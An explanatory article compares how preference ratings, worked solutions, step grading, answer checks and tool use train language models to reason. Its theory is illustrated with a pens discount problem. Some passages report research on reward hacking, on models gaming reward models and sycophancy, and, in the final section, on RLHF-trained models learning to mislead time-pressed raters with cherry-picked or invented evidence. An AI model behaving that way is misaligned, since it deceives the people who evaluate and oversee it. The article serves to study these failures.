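# What human preference ratings can and cannot teach a language model, compared with worked solutions, step-by-step grading and tool use

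## The training signals and what each one records

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not consistently answer questions, and it may respond to a question with more questions. In post-training, developers train the base model to follow instructions and work through problems.

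Post-training needs some record of what a good answer is. For chat assistants, the best-known record comes from people who compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers also use worked solutions for the model to imitate, grades for each step of a solution, automatic checks of the final answer, and the output of tools the model learns to call, such as calculators. What each of these records contains partly determines whether people's ratings can teach a model to reason or only to sound as if it does.

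Many current training recipes combine these signals. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon pipeline that trains one open base model in eight stages. It starts with imitation, followed by automatic checks on reasoning and code, instruction following, three stages of tool use, and finally preferences.

A small problem shows how the records differ. Three pens cost 2 pounds, and a customer buys twelve at 10% off. Twelve pens make four groups of three, which cost 8 pounds in total, or 7.20 after the discount. Suppose a model has written two answers. The fluent answer explains in full sentences that there are four groups, that they cost 8 pounds, and that the discount takes off 20 pence, leaving 7.80. It wrongly applies the discount to one group instead of the whole bill. The terse answer is a line of arithmetic: 12 ÷ 3 × 2 = 8, 8 × 0.9 = 7.20.

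### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as used for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The process starts with a model that has already learned to imitate example answers.

People then compare answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. For each pair, the dataset contains a preference label, which consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

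A rater in a hurry might prefer the fluent answer to the pens problem because it restates the problem, its first two steps are correct, and 7.80 looks about right for 8 pounds minus a small discount. The dataset would then record "fluent better than terse". A careful rater would have reversed that entry, but neither version would contain any information about the discount.

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that comparisons don't record how strongly the rater preferred the winner, or why. Some interfaces let raters record the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale. But Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that developers tend to reduce the scale to a plain winner and loser before training. He also points out that the winner need not be right. If the two answers had ended at 7.80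 and 8.00, one would still have been labeled the winner.

Nobody can afford a human verdict on every answer the model writes during training, so the next step fits a reward model, which predicts the raters' choices. Usually this is a language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. The link between numbers and labels comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

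P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the model means making the observed labels as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Suppose the reward model initially scores both answers to the pens question 0. The predicted chance that the rater prefers the fluent answer is then 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Training on the hurried rater's label raises the fluent answer's score and lowers the terse answer's. The loss falls to 0.31 when the gap between the scores reaches 1, and to 0.05 when it reaches 3.

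Only differences in score count here, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, stresses. Add 100 to every score and no predicted preference changes, so the scores have no natural zero that could stand for "correct". The size of a gap has a particular meaning too: it is the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other. If half the raters miss the slip over the discount and choose the fluent answer, the best-fitting gap is zero, however bad the slip is. (Theorists have proved, more generally, that comparisons lose information.)

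In the last step the language model practises. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the probability the current model gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 for an answer that the model has become ten times as likely to write. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on the kind of answers it has seen, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A model that drifts too far can produce answers that score well without being good, a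 failure known as reward hacking.

This objective has an exact solution. In the best model, each answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. So if the fluent pens answer outscores the terse one by 1 and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of fluent over terse by about 7.4. An answer that had zero probability in the starting model stays at zero whatever its score.

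Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on that formula. DPO replaces the separate reward model in the Bradley-Terry loss with β · log(π/π₀), so the language model trains directly on the comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

### Worked solutions

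Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in a supplied text, given the tokens before it, and doesn't require anyone to judge the model's own answers. When the text is a worked solution, the model is trained on every step as well as the final number. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) therefore count SFT on such solutions as a way to supervise the reasoning process.

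A worked solution to the pens problem might run: twelve pens are four groups of three; four groups cost 8 pounds; 10% of 8 pounds is 80 pence; 8 minus 0.80 is 7.20. This carries some information about where the model goes wrong, even though it contains no verdict on the fluent answer and never mentions the figure 7.80. The loss is the sum, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each one. Words that the model already predicts with probability 0.95 add 0.05 each. If the model expects "20 pence" and gives "80 pence" a probability of only 0.2, that one spot adds 1.61, and most of the correction is made there.

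This works well only when the model would have used the same method. A model that would multiply by 0.9 will assign low probability to half the tokens even though its own method is correct, and training will push it towards the author's wording as well as the author's arithmetic. The model is also trained only on what follows a correct line, so it gets no practice at detecting errors.

Worked solutions can come from language models as well as people. Chang and colleagues trained on about nine million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which include solutions that other language models wrote.

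### Grading the answer and grading the steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used both to train reward models. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model (PRM) predicts whether each step is right.

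"Let's Verify Step by Step" used automatic checks of final answers for its outcome labels. For its step labels, it used paid workers, who marked each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Uesato and colleagues had asked people only to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that contains false information or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They treated that step and all later ones as incorrect, and all earlier steps as correct.

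For the fluent pens answer, an answer checker records "wrong", while a step grader records "correct, correct, incorrect". With three steps there are four possible verdicts (no mistake, or a first mistake at step one, two or three), so the step grader supplies up to two bits of information where the answer checker supplies at most one. The gap widens as solutions get longer. Lightman and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem. Training an ORM attaches the label "wrong" to every token of the fluent answer, including the two correct steps, so the ORM has to learn from many other examples which part was wrong. A PRM's training labels already mark where the mistake is. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the PRM's step probabilities, so a PRM that gave the three steps 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10 would score the fluent answer at about 0.095.

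Checking only the final answer also lets some bad reasoning through. A third answer might read, "A pen costs 60 pence, so twelve cost 7.20." It divides 2 pounds by three incorrectly and omits the discount, but still reaches the right total. An answer checker would accept it, while a step grader would mark the first claim wrong.

Graders with different conventions can place the first error at different steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes step labels that come from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Those labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench, a standard test set for step graders, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. An answer that went straight from "8 pounds" to "7.20" might fail under the Lean rule but pass under the ProcessBench rule.

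### Verifiable rewards

A reward model predicts a verdict on an answer, so it is unnecessary when a program can check the answer directly. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. They kept the RLHF objective, including the drift penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returns a reward of 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the function extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer. For instructions such as "use fewer than 100 words", it tests whether the response meets the constraint. For code, the usual check is to run the program against a set of tests.

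The fluent pens answer therefore scores 0 and the terse one scores 10. Politeness and layout don't affect the score, and the score gives no information about the discount. In a common version of the training algorithm, the model writes a batch of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the batch average. If three of eight answers reach 7.20, everything in those three becomes more likely and everything in the other five becomes less likely, including their correct steps.

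If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that reinforcement learning can reshape only attempts that the model already makes. Chang and colleagues therefore drop problems that the model always solves and, in most stages, those it never solves.

Developers sometimes leave out preference ratings when they can check every response. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt used to train the model had a programmatic check, so a separate reward model would have added noise without any benefit.

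### Tool use

In tool-use training, the model learns to write a request to an outside program, wait for the result, and read it before going on. Part of this training is imitation, as in Chang and colleagues' recipe, where the examples alternate between reasoning, a tool call and the tool's output. The loss excludes the output, so the model practises deciding what to ask for and what to do with the reply, but not predicting the reply itself. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes real calls and receives a reward based on the outcome of the task. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists several such methods, including Search-R1, which combines reasoning with web-style search.

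A model that has reached "8 pounds" can use a calculator to work out 8 × 0.10 and get 0.8 before it commits to a discount, the step where the fluent answer went wrong. But the calculator doesn't check whether the model chose the right calculation. A model that misunderstood the problem as the fluent answer did would enter 2 × 0.10 and get 0.2, which is correct arithmetic but doesn't help. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related difficulty with error messages, where the tool's output is accurate but the model attributes the error to the wrong cause.

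### Format, source and timing

The terms "human feedback" and "verifiable rewards" each describe a combination of three properties of a training signal. The first is its format, which can be a comparison, a score or a text. The second is its source, which can be someone's impression or a check of whether the answer is correct. The third is its timing, meaning whether developers collect the signal once and store it or renew it as the model changes. The usual combinations are as follows.

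| Signal | Format | Usual source | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Comparison of two answers | A person's impression | Stored, sometimes renewed in rounds |
| Answer check (RLVR) | One score per answer | A program with the known answer or tests | Fresh for every answer |
| Step grade | One score per step | A person who knows the right answer | Stored, sometimes renewed in rounds |
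| Worked solution | Text | A person or another model | Stored |
| Tool result | Text | A program that runs the request | Fresh for every call |

Preference data doesn't have to come from human raters. Lambert describes preference data for mathematics that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. For the pens problem, the terse, correct answer would be labelled better than the fluent, incorrect one. The comparison still doesn't show where the mistake is, but the single bit it carries is now reliable. A preference label and an answer check carry about equally little information, and for reasoning, what they measure matters much more than how much they record.

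Step grades can also come from different sources. In *LeanPRM* they come from Lean, a formal checker, which can also mislabel steps. In one of the paper's examples, the mathematics of a step is sound, but the step is labeled an error because its Lean translation names a library lemma in a form that the software rejects. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes PRMs, which are trained to predict a verdict on each step, from programmatic checks, which compute it. A model can learn to game a PRM much as it can game any other reward model.

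Feedback can also take richer forms, such as a note under the fluent answer that reads, "You took the tenth off one group; take it off the whole 8 pounds." This note locates the mistake, explains it and gives the correction. Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of that information they keep. Training on the critique itself keeps all of it, process supervision reduces it to a number for each step, and the methods at the far end keep only a single preference. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the trade-off between the richness and efficiency of feedback as fundamental to RLHF. Written feedback is also hard to turn into a reward.

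Timing is the easiest of these to overlook because RLHF combines new answers with older judgements. The answers come from the model being trained (on-policy data), but the human judgements behind their scores may be months old and concern an earlier model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the current model's answers and training a new reward model, although most of their own comparisons came from the models they had before reinforcement learning. Basic DPO uses one fixed set of comparisons throughout. An answer checker's verdicts are always current because it computes a new one for each answer the model writes.

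An experiment that compares stored human ratings with RLVR changes the format, source and timing of the training signal all at once. If RLVR does better, that result alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

### Solving problems and checking one's own work

The evidence on these signals concerns two abilities. The first is solving problems, which has more than one measure. Uesato and colleagues count how often the final answer is wrong and, separately, how often an answer with the right final number contains a faulty step. The 60-pence answer counts as an error only on the second measure.

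The second ability is checking one's own work. Self-verification means judging whether an answer the model has just written is correct. Self-correction means revising a wrong answer into a correct one without outside help. A model might solve most pens problems and still be unable to identify the ones it got wrong. The standard RLHF pipeline doesn't directly train this ability, because the reward model judges the answers and the language model receives only a number. To self-correct, a model must not only suspect that 7.80 is wrong but change it to 7.20, and it must leave 7.20 unchanged if it has already written that.

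## Mathematical results on preference labels and final-answer rewards

Theorists can study the comparison format on its own by assuming that raters never make mistakes and will compare an unlimited number of the current model's answers. They can then ask whether comparisons are enough to find the best model. Theorists have also asked how much more data training needs when an error-free checker judges only the final answer than when each step gets a reward.

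### Preference labels as votes

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove that even perfect comparisons can lead to a poor model. They treat post-training as a routing problem, assuming that the model learns a fixed set of strategies during pretraining, such as answering directly, or working slowly and going back over earlier steps (backtracking). Post-training then changes only which strategy the model uses for each prompt. This is a simplification, but some evidence supports it. Base models already show reasoning behaviours, and reasoning can improve after training on flawed worked solutions or reinforcement learning on a single example.

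Every answer has a utility, a number for how good it is, and the rater always picks the answer with the higher utility. The model sorts prompts into a limited number of internal categories and has to treat all prompts in a category the same way.

Choosing a strategy for a category then resembles an election in which the prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. Each prompt's ballot ranks the strategies by the utility of the answers they give. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF picks the winner by Borda count. Under this rule, a candidate earns a point for every rival it beats on each ballot, so with two candidates the majority wins.

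Here is an invented example. A model cannot tell ten problems apart, and it has two strategies.

| Strategy | Utility on each of seven easy problems | Utility on each of three hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Backtracking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Backtracking is slightly worse on the easy problems, because the answer is longer than it needs to be, but it solves the hard ones, so it is clearly the better policy. Yet the direct answer wins seven out of ten comparisons. If the reward model also can't distinguish easy problems from hard ones, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of 7/3, or 0.85, in favour of the direct answer. With β at 0.5, RLHF then multiplies the odds of answering directly by about 5.4.

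A better algorithm wouldn't help. If the utility of backtracking on the hard problems were 0.1 instead of 0.9, backtracking's average utility would fall to 0.66 and answering directly would be the better policy, but the ten labels would be the same. An algorithm that uses only the labels would therefore choose the same policy in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always pick the best model for a developer from labels that record only which answer is better. In the proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on each prompt and still disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those labels gives both developers the same model, which is the worse model for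 one of them.

Zhao and colleagues' main theorem shows how much utility can be lost when an algorithm learns only from comparisons. For any such algorithm and any pretrained model with m strategies, there is a set of utilities for which the best reachable model's average utility exceeds the trained model's by a factor of order √m. Voting theorists call this ratio distortion. The result holds even with unlimited, error-free labels collected during training, provided that there are far more prompts than strategies or internal categories.

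The proof chooses the utilities after the algorithm has turned the rankings into a mixture of strategies. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten groups of prompts that the model can't distinguish, each with a different top-ranked strategy. Any mixture must use at least one of these ten strategies no more than a tenth of the time. The proof then picks utilities that fit the rankings but make the loss from underusing that strategy as large as possible. The group that ranks it first gets nearly 1 from it and nearly nothing from any other, while the remaining groups get about 0.01 from every strategy. The trained model averages roughly 0.019, while a model that always used the first group's favourite would average 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51.

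### Rater errors, ties and numerical scores

Real raters make mistakes, and those mistakes can help. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters err more often when two answers are close in quality. Under its formula, with the utilities from the ten-problem example, the direct answer wins only 52% of comparisons on an easy problem, where the difference is 0.1, while backtracking wins 71% on a hard one. Backtracking wins about 55% of comparisons over all ten problems, so most comparisons favor the better strategy. The error rates show how much better one answer is than the other, which perfect labels don't, and this is why some earlier theoretical work reached optimistic conclusions about RLHF.

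Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this. Errors may not vary with the strength of a preference, and even if they do, the developer has to know exactly how. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one answer corrects an obvious spelling mistake and another corrects dangerous medical advice. Both would win nearly every comparison, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so they can't show how often raters would disagree about that pair.

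A second theorem from Zhao and colleagues covers a different version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an answer wins is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. An answer worth 0.9 then beats one worth 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, and so does an answer worth 0.009 against one worth 0.001, even though the choice between those two barely matters. Win rates therefore reveal the ratio of utilities within a prompt but not which prompts matter. The worst-case loss is of order m, which is larger than the earlier √m bound even though the learner has more information, because this theorem allows some prompts to be worth far more than others, whereas the √m result holds even if the utilities for every prompt add up to 1.

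One workaround is to tell raters to record a tie unless one answer is much better. In the ten-problem example, the seven easy problems become ties and backtracking wins the other three. Zhao and colleagues consider this suitable only for a narrow set of tasks where success is close to all-or-nothing. Mathematics with a known answer is one of those tasks. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, raters judge correctness perfectly, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. A strategy's Borda score then rises in exact proportion to its accuracy, so comparisons rank strategies just as accuracy would. If the interface forces raters to choose, coin flips between equally good answers will even out, but a habit of preferring the shorter or smoother of two correct answers will bias the scores. That habit gives the direct strategy its seven wins in the example.

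The other remedy is to collect some numerical scores. Zhao and colleagues use a result about a voting rule called Acceptable Range Voting, which keeps distortion below a constant using a number of scores proportional to (log m)². Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 would multiply the required scores by four, while the number of possible pairs would grow about ten-thousandfold. The guarantee comes from work on ordinary elections, where each voter supplies that many scores, so in the analogy each prompt would need that many. The scores also have to reflect true utility, and how to design a scale that does this is an open problem.

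Whitfill and Slocum tested one such scale, money, with human raters. They collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much a rater would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, though no money changed hands. Raters reportedly needed only 6–10% longer than for a plain comparison. To let raters judge whole models, they then used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts. In 83% of 401 trials, DPO with plain comparisons put more weight on the model the rater preferred, and a version that used the amounts did so in 90%. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the version with amounts made the right choice in 92% and the version with plain comparisons in 33%. The missing information therefore matters, although plain comparisons still usually favoured the right model in this very simple setting.

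### A simulated rater's view of backtracking

Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning is especially vulnerable to the voting problem. They call backtracking a compromise candidate, a strategy that does fairly well on all prompts but seldom wins on any one. This causes trouble only if a model can't limit backtracking to when it is needed. They looked for signs of that in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on ten problems. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model, classified the instances of backtracking, and the vast majority corrected no error. R1 appears to backtrack as a general precaution, which fits the theory, but the sample was small and the classification relied mostly on another language model.

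They then tested whether preference labels would discourage the behaviour. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller Google model, wrote ten answers to each of 100 questions, 50 from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a broader benchmark. The researchers discarded the wrong answers and paired a correct answer that backtracked with one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro rated the pairs instead of people, using either instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT or a short request to pick the better answer.

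| Questions | Instructions | Chose backtracking | Chose no backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | InstructGPT-style | 22% | 78% |
| MATH | Short | 6% | 94% |
| LiveBench | InstructGPT-style | 41% | 52% |
| LiveBench | Short | 30% | 70% |

These pairs set the shortest direct answer against the longest backtracking one, so some of the effect could come from a preference for shorter answers. When the researchers used the shortest answer of each kind, the simulated rater still chose the direct answer in 72% and 78% of the MATH pairs and in 56% and 70% of the LiveBench pairs. Not every question yields a usable pair, so the sample is probably smaller than the number of questions suggests. All the percentages fit 18 pairs from MATH and 27 from LiveBench. If those are the true counts, 41% against 52% means 11 pairs against 14, which is no evidence of a preference either way. The MATH results are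 much harder to attribute to chance.

People might not choose as Gemini did. Whitfill and Slocum cite several studies in which preference-based measures rewarded longer answers, and backtracking makes answers longer.

Both answers in every pair were correct, so the experiment also leaves out the comparisons that most favour backtracking. On a hard problem the direct answer may be wrong, and a competent rater would then choose the one that backtracked. Suppose raters prefer the direct answer in 78% of pairs where both answers are right, and always choose backtracking where only backtracking succeeds. The direct strategy then wins a majority overall only if both strategies succeed on more than about 64% of the problems. So whether labels suppress backtracking depends heavily on how difficult the training problems are for the model, which the experiment did not vary.

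### Final answers and step rewards

Checking final answers avoids the voting problem but doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from final answers takes only moderately more data than learning from rewards for each step.

They consider solutions of H steps, where each step earns a hidden reward and the learner sees only the total. The learner has n stored solutions written by an earlier model. It looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then uses them as if someone had graded every step. For any new model, the resulting estimate of its average total reward is off by at most a constant times

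H^(3/2) · √( C · log(K/δ) / n )

To bring the error down to ε, the learner needs about H³ · C · log(K/δ) / ε² solutions, where H is the number of steps, C measures coverage, K is the number of candidate reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the requirement by eight if C stays the same. This growth is steep but polynomial. Under exponential growth, each additional step would multiply the requirement by the same factor.

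Coverage describes whether the stored solutions contain the situations the new model will get into. For each situation and each possible step in it, take the ratio to be how often the new model gets there and takes that step, divided by how often the old model did. C is the largest of these ratios. If the new model takes the discount off the whole bill in 60% of its solutions to the pens problem and the old model did so in 6%, the ratio for that step is 10. If the old model never did so, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

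The theorem is surprising because C is calculated one step at a time. Suppose an old model makes ten yes-or-no choices at random and a new one always says yes. The ratio is 2 for each choice, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for the full sequence. The obvious way to analyse learning from totals depends on the full-sequence ratio, which grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

Jia and colleagues avoid this by showing that errors in the fitted step rewards eventually show up in the totals. A fitted reward might be too high for one step and too low for a later one, so that the total still comes out right. But different solutions can reach the same intermediate result. In the pens problem, one solution might reach the 8-pound bill through four groups of three and another through the price of a single pen, and either might then apply the discount correctly or incorrectly. If the data contain all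 four combinations, a reward function that overvalued one route relative to the other would get at least one total wrong.

A language model's solutions, taken as raw text, don't cross in this way. The model's situation includes every word so far, so two solutions that reach 8 pounds in different words never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes, in effect, the ratio for the entire solution. Their favourable rate applies to language models only if differently worded texts with the same content can legitimately be treated as one situation. The theorem also assumes stored data, and they leave training on fresh attempts to later work.

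The result extends to comparisons between whole solutions, and to DPO, if raters follow the standard Bradley-Terry model. The bound keeps its form but gains a factor of V · e^(2V), where V is the largest total reward a solution can receive. Raising V from 1 to 2 multiplies the data needed by about 220. The increase is steep because raters who see two very unequal answers almost always pick the same one, so their labels contain little information about how unequal the answers are.

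This is compatible with the distortion theorems, because Jia and colleagues assume that raters make informative errors, which perfect raters don't. The learner recovers the reward behind the raters' choices, so if raters consistently overlook the slip over the discount, the reward model won't learn to penalize it, even with good coverage and plenty of data.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that gathers new attempts as it trains. Given good coverage, their algorithm needs only about H times as much data as a comparable method that uses step rewards, and they prove a similar guarantee for Bradley-Terry preferences. But final-answer rewards can be inadequate even when solutions are short. They construct two-step problems in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. A learner with step rewards needs about d²/ε² attempts to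 solve these, while one with only outcome rewards needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

They also find that a learner can fail if it first fits a reward model and then uses that model to guide exploration. In the worst case, it never visits the situations that would reveal the model's errors, no matter how long it runs. Unlike standard RLHF, their algorithm fits the rewards and the expected future returns together to prevent this.

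### How far back a final verdict can reach

In a long solution, an early step may leave almost no trace on the final answer. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, works out how much this matters. Compare two processes that differ only at step t, which is sound in one and faulty in the other, and that carry on in the same way afterwards. How many final verdicts does it take to tell them apart? Let Δ² be the statistical difference between the two just after step t, and suppose that each later step preserves at most a fraction η of it, with η below 1. To keep the combined error rate at or below ε, the number of verdicts must be at least

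(1 − ε)² / ( η^(H−t) · Δ² )

The requirement grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps. Later steps reduce the difference because they can correct an error or introduce one. If each later step has a 5% chance of switching the solution from sound to faulty or back, η is 0.81, and less than 1.5% of the original difference remains after 20 steps.

Solving the formula for distance gives the furthest a faulty step can be from the end and still be detected with a given number of verdicts. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. For a million verdicts and Δ² of 0.1, it is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 if η is 0.7. More data helps very little, since doubling the number of verdicts at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps. A check partway through is much more effective, because an early step then only has to affect the result of the next check. A 200-step solution with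 a horizon of 32 needs at least six evenly spaced checks, far fewer than one per step.

Emadi uses this to explain why networks trained on final outcomes to predict how a partial solution will turn out often give nearly the same prediction for every early step, a known problem in reinforcement learning. Emadi argues that this is the best possible prediction when outcomes contain so little information about the early steps. That may be right, but it depends on the value of η in real reasoning. Emadi confirmed the decay formula on artificial ten-state chains with η set in advance, so the figures of 110 and 32 steps illustrate the formula and don't describe any particular language model.

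Emadi's exponential lower bound is compatible with Jia and colleagues' polynomial upper bound because the two make different assumptions about coverage, C. Jia and colleagues treat C as bounded, while Emadi argues that it grows exponentially with the number of steps in long chains where any step may fail. In that case, Jia and colleagues' bound still holds but is no longer useful.

The two results also concern different goals. Jia and colleagues want a model that earns a high total reward, whereas Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was sound. If the effect of an early fault fades over later steps, a developer can't detect the fault from final verdicts, but it also does little harm to the final answer. With a million verdicts and a success rate near one half, a step at the edge of the horizon changes the chance of a right answer by roughly 0.05 percentage points. A developer who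 cares only about answers can tolerate missing one such step, although hundreds of them could add up to a noticeable loss. If the reasoning itself must be valid, as in a proof, missing even one faulty step is a failure.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The distortion theorems show that every algorithm does badly on at least one objective. That objective is chosen in the proof to exploit the algorithm's weakness, so the theorems don't show that developers would want such objectives or that they are common. No one knows how to count the strategies in a real model either, so √m can't be used as a forecast. The theorems do rule out a guarantee that enough labels, careful raters and fresh data would fix RLHF's problems with reasoning.

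The positive results apply to every problem that meets their assumptions, but one assumption is that the learner finds the best-fitting reward function, which training a large neural network may not do. Jia and colleagues infer that if step grading beats answer grading in practice, the likely cause is weak algorithms rather than too little information in the outcomes. This is plausible where coverage is good, but a proof can't settle it for language models, and the measured gaps between the two kinds of grading vary between experiments.

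How often preference labels mislead depends on how many training problems are hard for the model, how raters choose between two correct answers, and how well the model can tell when it needs to be careful. None of these papers derives any of these facts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that preference data will tend to suppress reasoning, but their theorems don't prove this. In a later controlled experiment, a preference reward raised mathematics scores, which is consistent with their theorems but is evidence against that prediction.

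## Experiments with human raters who have little time

Real raters, unlike the perfect ones a proof can assume, have a few minutes per answer and rely on shortcuts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive (Hosking and colleagues), long (Kabir and colleagues) or sycophantic, meaning that they agree with the reader (Sharma and colleagues). Training can amplify such habits. When Singhal and colleagues trained a model against a reward model built from users' upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, the trained model's answers became longer and worse.

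Hiring more raters tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not systematic ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets leaned in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These were judgements about values, on which raters may have no settled opinion. The correctness of a program or a sum doesn't depend on the rater's opinion, so experiments on such tasks can measure how far approval departs from correctness.

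### Training a model on hurried approval

Wen and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people. They tracked whether an answer was correct, whether a human rater approved it, and how much reward an automatic scorer gave it during training. If the scorer has the same weaknesses as the raters, a model can gain both reward and approval without becoming more accurate.

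The reading comprehension questions came from QuALITY, whose passages are roughly 5,000 tokens long. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The programming problems came from APPS, where a program counts as correct only if it passes every test, an average of 34 per problem. The models were Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters, which was small even at the time.

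Each model first learned to imitate example answers and was then trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The reading model's reward came either from a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions or from a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. There were too few human verdicts for programming, so the reward for programming depended on whether a program passed the two easiest APPS tests.

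Human raters then judged answers from before and after the training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. The 35 raters on the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten on the programming task, all engineering or computer science students, had ten minutes per question and could run the program on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

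In all three runs, raters' approval rose but correctness hardly changed. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that raters approved.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
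| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They hadn't simply become more generous. About half of the reading answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers would by itself lift overall approval by about 12 points. Overall approval rose by only 6, which implies that raters approved fewer of the correct answers. (The two figures come from slightly different sets of questions, so this is a rough calculation.)

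Raters also tried just as hard when judging the trained model's answers. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model's answers than on the other model's.

Before training, wrong arguments on the reading task were often easy to spot. Some relied on irrelevant evidence, and others switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After training, the wrong arguments were more consistent, and their evidence, whether cherry-picked or invented, was more convincing. In an argument about open-access journals, the model made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

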